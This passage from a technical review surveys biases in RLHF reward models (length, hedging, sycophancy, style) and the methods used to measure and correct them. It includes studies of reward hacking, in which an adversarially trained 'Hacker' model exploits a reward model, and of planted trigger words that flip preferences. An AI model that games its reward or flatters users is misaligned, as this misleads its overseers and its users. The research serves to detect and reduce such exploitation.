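Expressed uncertainty is easier to edit than length, because a fixed phrase can carry it. Fein and colleagues' edit is the hedged opening that also defines their uncertainty direction. With $C$ for a correct answer, $I$ for an incorrect one and $U$ for added uncertainty, they argue that a reward model capable of the task should follow this order:

$$r(C) \ge r(C{+}U) \ge r(I{+}U) \ge r(I)$$

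None of the five reward models followed it. The loss on hedged correct answers averaged 22.6 percentage points and ranged from 9.4 for DeBERTa to 30.6 for the smallest Skywork model. When the answer was wrong, the models also mostly preferred the version without a hedge. On multiple-choice maths questions, the Skywork Llama model scored the hedged version of a wrong answer above the plain version in only 0.7 per cent of pairs.

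Projecting out the uncertainty direction brought the loss of accuracy to between −3.6 and 1.8 points. The corrected model also favoured a hedge much more often when it didn't recognise the right answer than when it did. On PlausibleQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the Skywork Llama model originally preferred the plain version of a correct answer to the hedged one 98.8 per cent of the time on questions it got right and 87.2 per cent on questions it got wrong. After projection, the figures were 74.3 and 23.1 per cent.

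Fein and colleagues rank a plain correct answer above one with a needless hedge, but their correction moved the Skywork Llama model away from that ranking. On the maths questions the model got right, it had always scored the plain version higher. After projection it did so only 59.9 per cent of the time, and it scored the hedged version higher in the other cases.

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, added a random confidence rating to responses from RewardBench, using 7 to 10 for high confidence and 0 to 3 for low. When identical responses had different ratings, reward models consistently favoured the one with the high rating, whether the response was the benchmark's chosen or rejected one. The models also picked the rejected response much more often when it had the high rating and the chosen response had the low one.

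Leng and colleagues then fine-tuned a reward model to prefer high confidence ratings on chosen responses and low ones on rejected responses. The resulting model preferred low ratings on rejected responses, and its choices between responses without ratings hardly changed. This training needs no new labels, but it treats rater preference as a sign of correctness, so the reward model may learn to link confidence to what raters prefer instead of to correctness, as the user needs.

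Fein and colleagues measured which confidence label (low, medium or high) each reward model preferred on a correct answer, and correlated this preference with whether the model had ranked that answer first. They then removed the directions associated with the labels, varying the strength of the removal.

| Reward model | No correction | Half strength | Full strength | 1.5 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
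| Skywork Qwen 8B | 0.182 | 0.328 | 0.386 | 0.008 |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 0.068 | 0.069 | 0.146 | 0.000 |
| Allen Institute Llama 8B | 0.271 | 0.332 | 0.102 | 0.055 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 0.350 | 0.353 | 0.129 | −0.005 |
| DeBERTa | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.035 | 0.037 |

Full removal doubles the correlation for one 8-billion-parameter model and cuts it by more than half for the other two. Those two already gave higher scores to confidence ratings that partly matched the models' knowledge, and full removal discards that useful information along with the bias. A developer would have to test each model on questions with known answers to find the right strength of removal.

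### Comparing reward models with human votes

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used human preference as the standard in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, because there is usually no answer key for jargon or flattery. They studied five features: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy (agreeing with the user too readily) and vagueness. For each feature, they used RATE's double rewriting to make a pair of responses to each of 100 questions, where one response had more of the feature than the other. Three people judged each pair, and four reward models, all trained on the same preference dataset, scored it.

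The reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4 per cent of pairs, averaged over the five features. They preferred the longer version 60.1 per cent of the time, compared with 33.7 per cent for people, and the version with more jargon 47.5 per cent of the time, compared with 20.9 per cent for people. They preferred the version with more list structure 89.5 per cent of the time, but people chose it about as often. A developer who saw only the reward models' preferences would have mistaken this for the worst bias of the five.

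The training data partly explains this. When only one of two responses had a list structure, the training labels favoured it 65.5 per cent of the time. For jargon the figure was 54.4 per cent. The reward models strengthened some of these mild tendencies. On the edited pairs, the features had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's.

Bharadwaj and colleagues then fine-tuned the reward models to correct them. They took existing comparisons in which neither response had the feature, rewrote the rejected response to include it, and trained the models to keep preferring the chosen one. Average disagreement fell from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent, and RewardBench scores barely changed. The table gives the change for each feature in percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

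| Feature | Preference for the edited version | Disagreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |
| List structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |

Only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are clearly larger than zero. For length, the reward models' preference moved closer to the human rate, but their agreement with people on particular pairs hardly increased. For lists and sycophancy, agreement may have fallen slightly. Bharadwaj and colleagues call this overcorrection, since the models had not favoured either feature more than people did. The method makes overcorrection likely because the new examples include the feature only in rejected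 responses, so none of them shows the reward model a case where the response with a list is better.

The human votes are also weaker evidence for some features than for others. Bharadwaj and colleagues report agreement on a scale where 67 per cent means raters split two to one on every pair and 100 per cent means every vote was unanimous. Raters choosing at random would average 75 per cent, or somewhat less if they sometimes declared a tie. Agreement was 71.9 per cent for length and 74.1 per cent for sycophancy, so much of the measured disagreement on those features could be noise in the votes. Agreement was highest for vagueness, at 85.7 per cent, but Bharadwaj and colleagues judged those pairs themselves because the questions needed specialist knowledge. Unlike the recruited raters, they knew what the experiment was about.

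### Looking for biases nobody listed

All of these experiments start with a feature that someone already suspected, but searching the data can reveal others. Ravuru and Srivastava's automatic search of RewardBench 2 found that nine of the ten strongest patterns in its Focus category, which tests whether responses stay on topic, were about form (mostly length and formatting) rather than particular words. These patterns were more common in the rejected responses. In the factuality category, Markdown headers predicted the label. Such patterns are good candidates for editing experiments on a reward model.

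Another approach is to search for biases in the reward model. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Wang and colleagues in which language models repeatedly propose possible biases and test them. He and colleagues train a language model to suggest what a reward model is responding to. The language model reads a higher-scoring and a lower-scoring response to the same prompt and describes behaviours that might explain the gap. A rewriter then adds each behaviour to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one. If the suggestion is right, the first change should raise the score and the second should lower it. He and colleagues use suggestions that pass both tests as good examples for further training, and some of the others as bad ones.

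Testing in both directions helps with the problem that RATE addresses. If the rewriter polishes every response it edits, scores will tend to rise whatever the edit, so a false suggestion will often pass the first test but fail the second. Across three reward models, 38 to 48 per cent of the fully trained explainers' suggestions passed both tests. For GPT-4o without special training, the figure was 35 to 38 per cent. About 25 per cent would pass if edits moved scores up or down at random, so the explainers find real effects, but more than half of their suggestions fail.

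Someone must also decide which of the confirmed behaviours are biases, and He and colleagues choose those that seem unrelated to the substance of a response. They write these behaviours into rejected responses and fine-tune the reward model on the result. If the search finds that a reward model favours responses that restate the question, the restatement could be padding, or it could help a reader who asked something ambiguous. The search shows only that restating the question raises the score. The training also has the same weakness as Bharadwaj and colleagues' method, because the model sees each suspect behaviour only in rejected responses.

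### From a biased score to a biased policy

An editing experiment shows that a reward model scores one version of a response higher than another, but not whether a policy will ever produce the higher-scoring version. Reber and colleagues acknowledge that, with their method, it isn't clear how a measured effect on the reward translates into the behaviour of a model trained with that reward.

Many of the experiments count how often the reward model prefers the edited version, which ignores the size of the difference in score. Two reward models might each prefer the wordier version in 80 per cent of pairs, one by 0.02 points and the other by 2. Training on the second would change a policy far more, because the odds of a response grow exponentially with its score.

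The starting policy also matters, because if it almost never uses jargon, training may not produce enough examples for it to learn that jargon raises its reward. In addition, a rewriter produces the edited pairs by following instructions, while a policy in training can arrive at combinations of features that no experimenter thought to request.

Leng and colleagues then trained policies, which changed in the direction the editing results had suggested. Ordinary reinforcement learning made them more overconfident. When an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy was trained with the corrected reward model instead, the average gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy on GSM8K fell by 6.44 points, and its accuracy rose by 2.73 points. A quarter of the single-turn prompts used with the corrected reward model asked for a confidence rating, while the ordinary training prompts didn't. But the prompts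 alone don't explain the improvement, because when Leng and colleagues used the same prompts with the ordinary reward model, the policies' stated confidence matched their accuracy less well.

A reward model's bias against hedging doesn't always make the policy trained on it overconfident. Lamparth and colleagues trained a policy with the Skywork Llama reward model, whose accuracy fell by 27 points when the correct answer included a hedge. The policy became overconfident only when they added a length penalty, although the penalty didn't change the reward model's scores for hedged or plain answers.

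## What remains measurable inside corrected models

A reward model represents a response as thousands of internal numbers, called activations, before it produces a score. These activations can still encode the response's length after a correction has removed length from the score. Researchers test for this with a probe, a simple classifier trained to recover a feature from a model's activations or from its score.

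To build a probe for verbosity, you run the reward model on wordy and concise responses, save its final internal state for each one, and train a classifier such as logistic regression to tell them apart. You then test the classifier on new responses. The usual measure is the AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen wordy response above a randomly chosen concise one. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

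A probe's high AUC shows that the activations contain the feature, but not that the score depends on it. Suppose the final state has only two numbers, one for accuracy and one for length, and the reward head gives accuracy a weight of 1 and length a weight of 0. A probe would recover length perfectly, but changing the length number would not change the score. To show dependence, an experimenter has to change the feature, either in the text or in the activations, and see whether the score changes.

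### What linear erasure guarantees

Linear concept erasure edits activations so that no linear probe can recover a chosen feature. Iterative Nullspace Projection (INLP), which Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2020, trains a linear classifier, removes the direction it uses, and trains another classifier on what is left. It repeats this until new classifiers do no better than guessing. LEACE, a 2023 method by Belrose and colleagues, calculates a single edit that changes the activations as little as possible. If $z$ is the feature and $\mathbf{h}'$ the edited state, LEACE ensures that

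$$\text{Cov}(\mathbf{h}', z) = 0$$

For a feature that is either present or absent, this means that responses with the feature and responses without it have the same average state. If the reward head is linear, the score is also uncorrelated with the feature, because $\text{Cov}(\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{h}', z) = \mathbf{w}^{\top}\text{Cov}(\mathbf{h}', z) = 0$. Erasing length from the final state therefore leaves the score uncorrelated with length, at least on the kind of responses used to calculate the edit. As with subtraction from the score, the score may still depend on length nonlinearly.

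A non-linear probe may still recover the feature. Suppose that, along some direction, wordy and concise responses both average 0 after erasure, but wordy responses have a standard deviation of 2 and concise ones have a standard deviation of 1. A linear probe gets an AUC of 0.5, while a probe that uses the distance from 0 gets 0.70 because wordy responses tend to lie farther from 0.

The layer the developer edits also matters. Only the linear head processes an edited final state, but the output of an edited early layer passes through all the later layers, which are non-linear. Sun and colleagues found that features responding to Markdown formatting were concentrated in layers 1 to 3. Suppressing the strongest of these features raised accuracy on RM-Bench's hard pairs by 7.3 points on average, so the scores did depend on them. But the more than 20 layers after the edited ones could in principle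 rebuild some of the formatting signal from whatever the edit missed.

### Removing one direction

Fein and colleagues divide reward model biases into two classes by whether a simple linear correction can fix them. Removing a linear direction reduces low-complexity biases, such as those involving length, uncertainty and answer position, though they don't claim that these biases are strictly linear inside the model. High-complexity biases, such as sycophancy and sensitivity to model-specific style, are mixed with useful signals and depend on context.

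They used INLP to look for evidence of this division in the activations. For each reward model and feature, they trained a logistic regression on the final state, removed the direction it found, and trained another. The table gives the AUC before and after removal.

| Reward model | Length | Position | Uncertainty | Sycophancy | Style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.84 → 0.61 | 0.65 → 0.52 | 0.81 → 0.53 | 0.49 → 0.53 | 0.73 → 0.54 |
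| Allen Institute Llama 8B | 1.00 → 0.51 | 0.89 → 0.54 | 1.00 → 0.55 | 0.61 → 0.38 | 0.66 → 0.54 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 1.00 → 0.59 | 0.64 → 0.52 | 0.87 → 0.52 | 0.61 → 0.49 | 0.67 → 0.62 |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 1.00 → 0.66 | 0.94 → 0.52 | 0.93 → 0.56 | 0.77 → 0.46 | 0.72 → 0.54 |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 1.00 → 0.77 | 0.89 → 0.51 | 1.00 → 0.52 | 0.57 → 0.51 | 0.85 → 0.53 |

In the Allen Institute model, removing one direction lowered the AUC for length from 0.996 to 0.509, close to chance. The AUCs for uncertainty and position fell to between 0.51 and 0.56 in every model. Length remained readable in the smallest Skywork model, with an AUC of 0.77, and Fein and colleagues suggest that this model encodes length along several directions.

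These figures are a poor guide to how much each score depends on length. DeBERTa had the lowest AUC for length before the removal, but it showed the strongest length bias in the experiment with wordy maths solutions. The figures after the removal also don't predict how well the length correction worked in that experiment. The correction closed about three quarters of the accuracy gap in the smallest Skywork model, where length stayed most readable, but only about a quarter in the Skywork Llama model, where the AUC fell to 0.59.

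Part of the mismatch may arise because the test and the correction remove different directions. INLP removes the direction its classifier relies on, while the correction removes the difference between the two groups' average states. Suppose wordy responses average 2 points higher on each of two internal numbers, whose noise is normal and independent with standard deviations of 1 and 2. The best linear classifier relies mostly on the first number and has an AUC of 0.94. Removing its direction leaves an AUC of 0.70, because much of the second number's signal survives. Removing the difference between the averages leaves an AUC of exactly 0.50.

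At full strength, the difference-of-means correction makes the two groups' averages equal on the examples used to build it, so no linear probe can separate the groups there. An AUC of 0.77 after one round of INLP is therefore compatible with a length correction that leaves no linear trace of length on those examples, though the correction could still leave one on other kinds of writing.

### Why sycophancy and style are harder

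The sycophancy probe is meant to distinguish agreement with a wrong suggestion from agreement with a right one. Its low AUC means that the reward models represent the two kinds of agreement in similar ways, though agreement itself may still be detectable in the activations. A correction that removes agreement will therefore tend to remove both kinds.

Fein and colleagues tried to correct sycophancy by building a direction from responses that agreed or disagreed with the user's suggestion and projecting it out. On BigBench, a collection of varied reasoning and knowledge tasks, the share of questions on which a wrong suggestion overrode the Skywork Qwen 8B model's right answer fell from 36.5 to 16.0 per cent. But the share on which a right suggestion corrected the model's own error also fell, from 57.0 to 16.8 per cent. The Allen Institute model got worse on both measures on multiple-choice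 maths questions. After the correction, wrong suggestions overrode its right answers 88.7 per cent of the time, up from 75.6, and right suggestions corrected its errors 27.6 per cent of the time, down from 96.3. The scores clearly depend on agreement, and removing this direction is too crude a way to reduce the harmful part of that dependence.

The INLP evidence that style resists correction is weaker. Removing one direction lowered the AUC for style to about 0.54 in four of the five models, below the AUC for length in most of them. Style was harder to detect before any removal, which fits Fein and colleagues' view that no single direction captures it, but the drop after one removal looks much like the drop for the supposedly simple features.

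Fein and colleagues measured sensitivity to style by calculating how much more probable a response was under one language model than under a panel of others, and correlating this with the reward. All five reward models gave higher scores to responses typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37, although two were built on Llama and one on DeBERTa. The smallest Skywork model slightly disfavoured the style of its own base model, with a correlation of −0.05. Style sensitivity therefore doesn't look like a simple preference for the base model's style. However, Fein and colleagues cite a study by Malik and colleagues, which found that reward models on average rank responses from their own base model's family slightly higher.

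Correcting for length or formatting doesn't target leanings like these. The correlations also don't show that style itself raises the score, because responses typical of Qwen2.5 may be better than the others in the sample.

### Non-linear traces in a corrected score

*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) directly tests what remains after a linear correction. It uses 8-billion-parameter Llama models, each fine-tuned to predict one measure of how people received human-written texts, such as whether a story earned many upvotes or whether a conference accepted a paper.

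Like reward models, these predictors score text based on human preference. But they learn from real-world outcomes instead of comparisons between chatbot responses, and nobody in these tests trained a policy on their scores. Some of the spurious features are also specific to the setting, such as when someone posted a joke.

Spangher and colleagues first compiled a list of spurious features for each task. For example, they shuffled a text's words and checked whether a supposed measure of quality still predicted success, which would suggest that it was measuring length or vocabulary. A language model then judged whether each candidate concerned the quality of the work or only its context. They stress that no statistic can settle that question.

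They then fitted a linear regression on one part of the data to predict each score from all the listed features, and subtracted its predictions from the scores in another part. The table shows how well the scores separated successful texts from unsuccessful ones, again as an AUC. The last column gives the loss when they shuffled the features among the texts, which removes any real connection and leaves only estimation error.

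| Task | Features removed | AUC before | AUC after | Loss with shuffled features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story upvotes | 70 | 0.792 | 0.737 | 0.008 |
| Paper citations | 57 | 0.884 | 0.773 | 0.029 |
| Joke upvotes | 58 | 0.747 | 0.641 | 0.004 |
| Paper acceptance | 43 | 0.777 | 0.654 | 0.008 |
| News coverage of press releases | 23 | 0.774 | 0.729 | 0.034 |

Nearly all of the loss for jokes came from variance that the predictor shared with the listed features, but about three quarters of the loss for press releases was estimation error. Without the shuffled comparison, a developer could easily mistake this error for evidence that the predictor relied on spurious features.

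Spangher and colleagues also removed larger and larger random subsets of the features to see whether the AUC levelled off. For stories it flattened at about 0.738, so removing more features of the same sort would probably change little. For votes on maths answers it was still falling after every feature on the list had been removed. A flat curve suggests that a list is long enough, but the list may still lack a kind of feature that nobody thought to include.

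One linear and three non-linear probes tested whether the listed features could still be recovered from the corrected scores after the regression. The non-linear probes were a small neural network, a set of decision trees and a nearest-neighbour method. The linear probe did no better than chance on any of the 13 tasks. In seven tasks, a non-linear probe still found a connection, accounting for 2 to 11 per cent of the corrected score's variance. Before correction, the listed features had accounted for 20 to 57 per cent. The individual features that could still be recovered mostly concerned length, volume and the use of templates.

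The remaining traces mattered little for prediction. Subtracting them as well lowered the AUC by at most 0.021 (for jokes), and by no more than 0.005 in eight tasks. For stories, it fell from 0.737 to 0.735. This is fairly good evidence that a linear correction can remove most of a score's dependence on a long list of measured features, at least on ordinary texts. A policy trained on the score could still shift towards producing texts where the remaining dependence is stronger.

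The result was very different when Spangher and colleagues edited a hidden state instead of a score. In one task, they used LEACE to erase a concept from a state of 4,096 numbers. Afterwards, a linear probe had an AUC of 0.47, close to chance, but a small neural network still recovered the concept with an AUC of 0.96. A linear reward head couldn't use most of what the network found, but a non-linear head might, and so might any model layers after the edit.

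Linear subtraction also removes quality that happens to accompany a listed feature, so Spangher and colleagues treat the corrected results as lower bounds. In ten of the 13 tasks, subtraction reduced the predictor to or below the level of a simpler model based on criteria that someone could state in words, but they don't conclude that the predictor's advantage was spurious in all ten. They are more doubtful about paper acceptance, because the spurious features alone predicted it with an AUC of 0.690, higher than the corrected predictor's 0.654.

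### Finding the features that move the score

A probe can't say how much a feature contributes to a score, but a decomposition of the reward can. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, use a sparse autoencoder to express the final state as a mixture of learned features. Because the reward head is linear, the reward becomes a sum:

$$\hat{R}(x,y) = \sum_i \omega_i f_i(x,y) + c, \qquad \omega_i = \mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{d}_i$$

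Here $f_i$ is how active a feature is, $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the direction it adds to the state, and $\omega_i$ is the weight the head gives that direction. A length feature with an activation of 5 and a weight of 0.01 adds only 0.05 points, even though a probe would find it easily. A flattery feature with an activation of 0.5 and a weight of 2 adds 1 point.

One method for finding features that a policy exploits starts with responses known to have earned high rewards without being good. It flags a feature if its average contribution in those responses is positive and more than two standard deviations above normal. The flagged features reportedly identify exploitative responses with over 90 per cent precision. A flagged feature could still be legitimate, because if the padded responses in the sample also contained more explanation, a feature that tracks explanation could be flagged.

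IR³ reconstructs a reward by comparing responses from before and after RLHF, rather than decomposing the reward model that trained the policy. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that different rewards can produce the same policy. The reconstructed reward had a correlation of at least 0.89 with the original, but the remaining difference could include the dependence that a developer is looking for.

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) shows how much the choice of probe matters. The study changed pairs of responses until a reward model reversed its preference, by paraphrasing them, adding stock phrases or using a trigger word planted during training. A small neural network could then tell reversed pairs from ordinary ones using sparse autoencoder features, but the separation was barely visible in the raw hidden states. The autoencoder computes its features from those same states,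 so it can't have added any information. One possible reason is that the raw version averages the states over all the tokens in a response, which can hide a feature active on only a few of them. A probe that finds nothing in a corrected reward model may likewise be missing information that is there.

The study also suppressed the features that the changes had activated most, to test whether the scores depended on them. This substantially reduced the number of wrong preferences without retraining, so the scores did depend on those features. The original reversals may not all have been errors, though, because one test added a warning that the better response might be harmful or misleading, and a person might reasonably take that into account.

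Information in a reward model's activations that its score doesn't reflect can help detect exploitation. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026), Beigi, Jin and colleagues train a language model, the Hacker, to earn high scores from a fixed reward model. A classifier called the Auditor learns to use the reward model's activations to distinguish the Hacker's exploits from good responses, which the score alone can't do because both score highly.

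A Hacker trained only to cheat on coding tests also became 22.5 per cent more sycophantic, and an Auditor trained on one kind of exploit helped suppress others. Different exploits may therefore leave similar traces in the activations. If so, correcting one surface feature would leave much of the shared weakness in place. But the Auditor's good examples come from the preference data and its bad ones from the Hacker, so it may partly have learned to recognise the Hacker's writing. Beigi and colleagues reduce this risk by drawing the prompts for both sets of examples from the same distribution and discarding Hacker responses that don't look exploitative, but the good and bad examples still have different writers.

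## What happens when responses are selected or trained with a corrected reward

The most direct test of a correction is to select responses or train a policy with it and compare the results with those of the uncorrected reward. Researchers usually ask a language model to judge the two sets of responses, or count correct answers to problems with known solutions. Most published corrections do well on such tests, but the results depend on how the judge treats length and on which other changes the researchers look for.

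### Gains over an uncorrected reward

Zhao and colleagues tested FiMi-RM, which fits a curve to the length bias and then trains the reward model to stop following it. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B on Anthropic's dialogue data, then used the reward models for best-of-8 selection and for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of responses without a reinforcement learning stage. In DPO, the reward model only decided which response in each of 8,000 stored pairs counted as better.

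GPT-4 then compared the resulting responses to AlpacaEval instructions with those of the fine-tuned starting model. The table gives the length-controlled win rate, a statistical estimate of how often GPT-4 would prefer the resulting responses if they were as long as the starting model's.

| Policy and use | Uncorrected | ODIN | FiMi-RM | Tokens, uncorrected | Tokens, FiMi-RM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
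| Qwen, best-of-8 | 68.3% | 71.4% | 72.6% | 148 | 125 |
| Gemma, best-of-8 | 62.9% | 63.5% | 66.7% | 179 | 123 |
| Qwen, DPO | 58.6% | 58.9% | 62.2% | 254 | 174 |
| Gemma, DPO | 57.4% | 58.0% | 59.5% | 267 | 189 |

Win rates without the length adjustment also rose in all four settings, by 1.8 to 5.6 points, so the gains don't depend on the adjustment. On MT-Bench, which scores multi-turn conversation out of 10, the DPO policies improved from 4.44 to 4.82 for Qwen and from 3.53 to 3.99 for Gemma. Both gained 1.6 points on IFEval, which tests whether a response follows precise instructions.

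For Qwen, accuracy on stored human comparisons slipped from 70.1 to 69.8 per cent, which would not have predicted any of this. The correction made the reward model less accurate when raters had chosen the longer response (80.7 to 73.6 per cent) and more accurate when they had chosen the shorter one (56.9 to 65.7 per cent).

Zhao and colleagues give no margins of error. With AlpacaEval's 805 instructions, chance alone moves a win rate near 65 per cent by about 1.7 points, so the smallest gains could be luck. But luck is a poor explanation for the whole pattern, because the gains are consistent. Lamparth and colleagues count seven settings in Zhao and colleagues' paper, including two other training algorithms, and in all of them the length-controlled win rate rose while responses got shorter.

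Crome, which trains on rewrites that change one aspect of quality at a time, also did well. Lamparth and colleagues report that a Gemma-2-9B policy trained with it through three rounds of DPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 59.9 per cent on AlpacaEval 2.0, against 52.4 per cent with the uncorrected reward model. GPT-4 Turbo judges the benchmark by comparing each response with one of its own. Average length fell by only about 4 per cent, so the gain did not come mainly from shorter responses. In a separate best-of-N test, responses selected with Crome refused harmless requests 0.1 to 0.7 points more often at every N than those selected with the uncorrected model.

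Some of the reported gains are much larger. RRM, which adds responses from other prompts to the training data, raised a Gemma policy's length-controlled win rate from 33.5 to 52.5 per cent. Kim and colleagues' counterfactual pairs raised a 3-billion-parameter policy's rate from 19.0 to 37.2 per cent. Both policies wrote shorter responses. Shen and colleagues, who used a small reward model to absorb the length bias, are among the few to have had both people and language models judge the responses. Counting ties as half, human raters preferred the corrected policy's responses 57.5 per cent of the time, and GPT-4 did so 59.6 per cent of the time.

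Li and colleagues report that RLHF performance improved across a range of benchmarks when they used DIR to correct for length, sycophancy and format. Lamparth and colleagues object that this evidence doesn't distinguish removing a bias from improving generally on the tasks. For example, a reward model could get better at judging maths while still rewarding flattery just as much.

ODIN, the two-headed model from 2024, has a more mixed record. In the original experiments, its policies outscored those from ordinary reward models at the same response length. However, those scores came from comparisons with the starting model, and the only trained policy compared directly with ODIN's was one trained with a length penalty. Later researchers who rebuilt ODIN as a baseline got conflicting results. It beat the uncorrected reward model in all four of Zhao and colleagues' settings, by 0.4 to 3.1 points.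 Bu and colleagues found that its policy won 28 per cent of comparisons with the uncorrected one and lost 31 per cent. Kim and colleagues measured a length-controlled win rate of 12.2 per cent for ODIN's policy, against 19.0 without correction. Lamparth and colleagues point out that this ODIN policy also did worse than the model it started from, so the training may have failed.

### Length-controlled and ordinary win rates

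Shinoda and colleagues compared their neuron-editing method, CIRM, with a fixed length penalty and with Huang and colleagues' calibration, which subtracts the typical score at each length. Two reward models, with 2 and 7 billion parameters, ranked five responses to each of about 60,000 prompts. The highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt formed a training pair for DPO. The table shows average results across the four combinations of reward model and policy (Llama or Gemma).

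| Correction | Length-controlled win rate | Ordinary win rate | Length in characters | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 53.3% | 2,068 | 7.79 |
| Fixed length penalty | 52.8% | 47.9% | 1,616 | 7.72 |
| Calibration | 50.9% | 50.4% | 1,807 | 7.71 |
| CIRM | 49.6% | 54.6% | 2,052 | 7.80 |

The length penalty and calibration raised the length-controlled win rate in all eight cases and lowered the ordinary win rate in seven, so GPT-4 Turbo usually rated the uncorrected policies higher when its judgments weren't adjusted for length. The win rates don't show whether it was rewarding padding or useful detail. If it was padding, the length-controlled win rate is the better guide, and the crude length penalty is the best of the three corrections. If it was useful detail, the ordinary win rate is closer to the truth, and the length penalty and calibration both made the policies worse.

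RM-Bench results suggest that calibration overcorrected at least one reward model. The larger model's accuracy fell from 88.4 to 59.6 per cent on easy pairs, where the correct response has the richer style, and rose from 49.8 to 80.1 per cent on hard pairs, where the wrong response does. Calibration replaced its strong preference for rich style with a preference for plain style, and its accuracy on pairs with matching styles fell slightly. Llama and Gemma policies trained with the calibrated scores still each gained 5 points in length-controlled win rate.

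CIRM had smaller effects, but it raised the length-controlled win rate in all four combinations and the ordinary win rate in three. Response length hardly changed. Shinoda and colleagues say that CIRM maintained or improved MT-Bench scores, although two of the four scores fell slightly.

Calibration did better in Huang and colleagues' own DPO experiments. According to Lamparth and colleagues, it raised length-controlled win rates by about 9.5 points for two Llama configurations and about 7 points for two Gemma ones. Uncalibrated DPO had lowered the average score on eight other benchmarks, and calibration recovered part of that loss, though the average could hide a fall on an individual benchmark.

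### Prompts that need a long answer

A correction that treats length the same way on every prompt should do the most harm when the longer answer is better. Bu and colleagues tested this in 2025. According to Lamparth and colleagues' summary of the results, length-balanced training data and ODIN's two heads both weakened the relation between reward and length. But both also lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on length-sensitive prompts, where raters preferred the longer response.

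In ALBM, Bu and colleagues keep the length head that ODIN discards and weight its score according to the prompt. Length can then raise a response's reward when the prompt asks for a detailed travel plan, but not when it asks for a capital city. They trained policies from the same 7-billion-parameter Vicuna model, and GPT-4o compared each policy's responses with those of a policy trained with an uncorrected reward model.

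| Correction | Won | Lost | Tokens, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length-balanced data | 25% | 45% | 125 |
| ODIN | 28% | 31% | 206 |
| ALBM | 37% | 28% | 228 |

The uncorrected policy averaged 261 tokens and the starting model 198, so the policy trained on balanced data wrote shorter responses than the starting model. ALBM shortened responses the least and did best. This supports the theoretical argument that no single length correction suits every kind of prompt, but each figure comes from one training run. ODIN may have done worse here partly because Bu and colleagues compared policies after the same number of training steps, whereas the original ODIN paper compared them at equal length.

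ALBM learns from raters how long the response to each prompt should be. If raters mistake padding for quality on essay prompts in particular, ALBM will learn to reward padding on those prompts. Its results are good evidence that what raters want varies by prompt, but weaker evidence about expert judgement or correctness.

Singhal and colleagues had earlier got mixed results with balanced data. According to Lamparth and colleagues, balancing cut the reward model's accuracy on WebGPT from 61.5 to 52.6 per cent, close to chance. On the Stack data, it removed nearly all of the correlation between reward and length, and the resulting policy beat the ordinary one in 57 per cent of comparisons. On RLCD, the correlation only fell from 0.67 to 0.62, and the new policy won just 44 per cent of comparisons. Overcorrecting for length is unlikely to explain that loss, because the correlation barely changed.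 Balancing also discards training examples, which could have weakened the reward model in other ways.

### Length bias in penalised DPO policies

DPO has no separate reward model to correct, but every policy it trains has an implicit reward. If training makes a response $k$ times as probable as it was under the starting model, its implicit reward is $\beta \log k$, up to a constant for each prompt. Park and colleagues added a length penalty to the DPO loss in 2024, and the penalty shortened responses. Lamparth and colleagues report that when Park and colleagues measured implicit reward on responses from the trained policies, length still explained 19 to 37 per cent of its variance in 11 of the 12 penalised settings (correlations of about 0.44 to 0.61).

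Park and colleagues had found a similar contrast in standard DPO. Its implicit reward was only weakly related to length on the kind of comparisons used in training, so a developer who checked those would have seen little to correct, but it was substantially related to length on the policy's own responses.

Some of the relation may come from the form of the implicit reward, which is a sum over tokens. Lu and colleagues argue that such a sum tends to grow with the number of terms. The share of variance doesn't measure whether the longer responses were better, but it does show that the reward can still depend on length when output is shorter.

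The penalty may also have reduced quality in one setting, a summarisation task with a KL coefficient of 0.05. The win rate against the dataset's preferred summaries, judged by GPT-4, fell from about 56 per cent to 45 and 44 per cent under the two penalty strengths. Park and colleagues describe the fall as not statistically significant, while Lamparth and colleagues estimate that it is. Each figure comes from a single run, so neither calculation accounts for variation between runs. Changes in the other settings were within two standard errors.

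### A length penalty and factual accuracy

Lamparth and colleagues ran the clearest experiment on bias substitution. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that scores several responses to a prompt and favours those that beat the group's average. The reward was the Skywork Llama model's score minus a penalty:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\,\frac{\text{tokens}(y)}{100}$$

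They set $\lambda$ to 0, 4 or 8 and trained four policies at each value, each with a different random seed and for 600 steps. The training prompts came from UltraFeedback, a general collection of instructions.

They then tested the policies on factual questions from MMLU, which is multiple-choice and needs only a letter, and TriviaQA, where the policy had to produce an answer and give a probability that it was correct. Claude Haiku 4.5 graded the TriviaQA answers against the official ones. The ranking measure in the table is the probability that a policy's stated confidence is higher for a correct answer than for a wrong one. The last row is the share of initially correct answers that became wrong after the user asked whether the policy was sure.

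| Measure | Starting model | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 4$ | $\lambda = 8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
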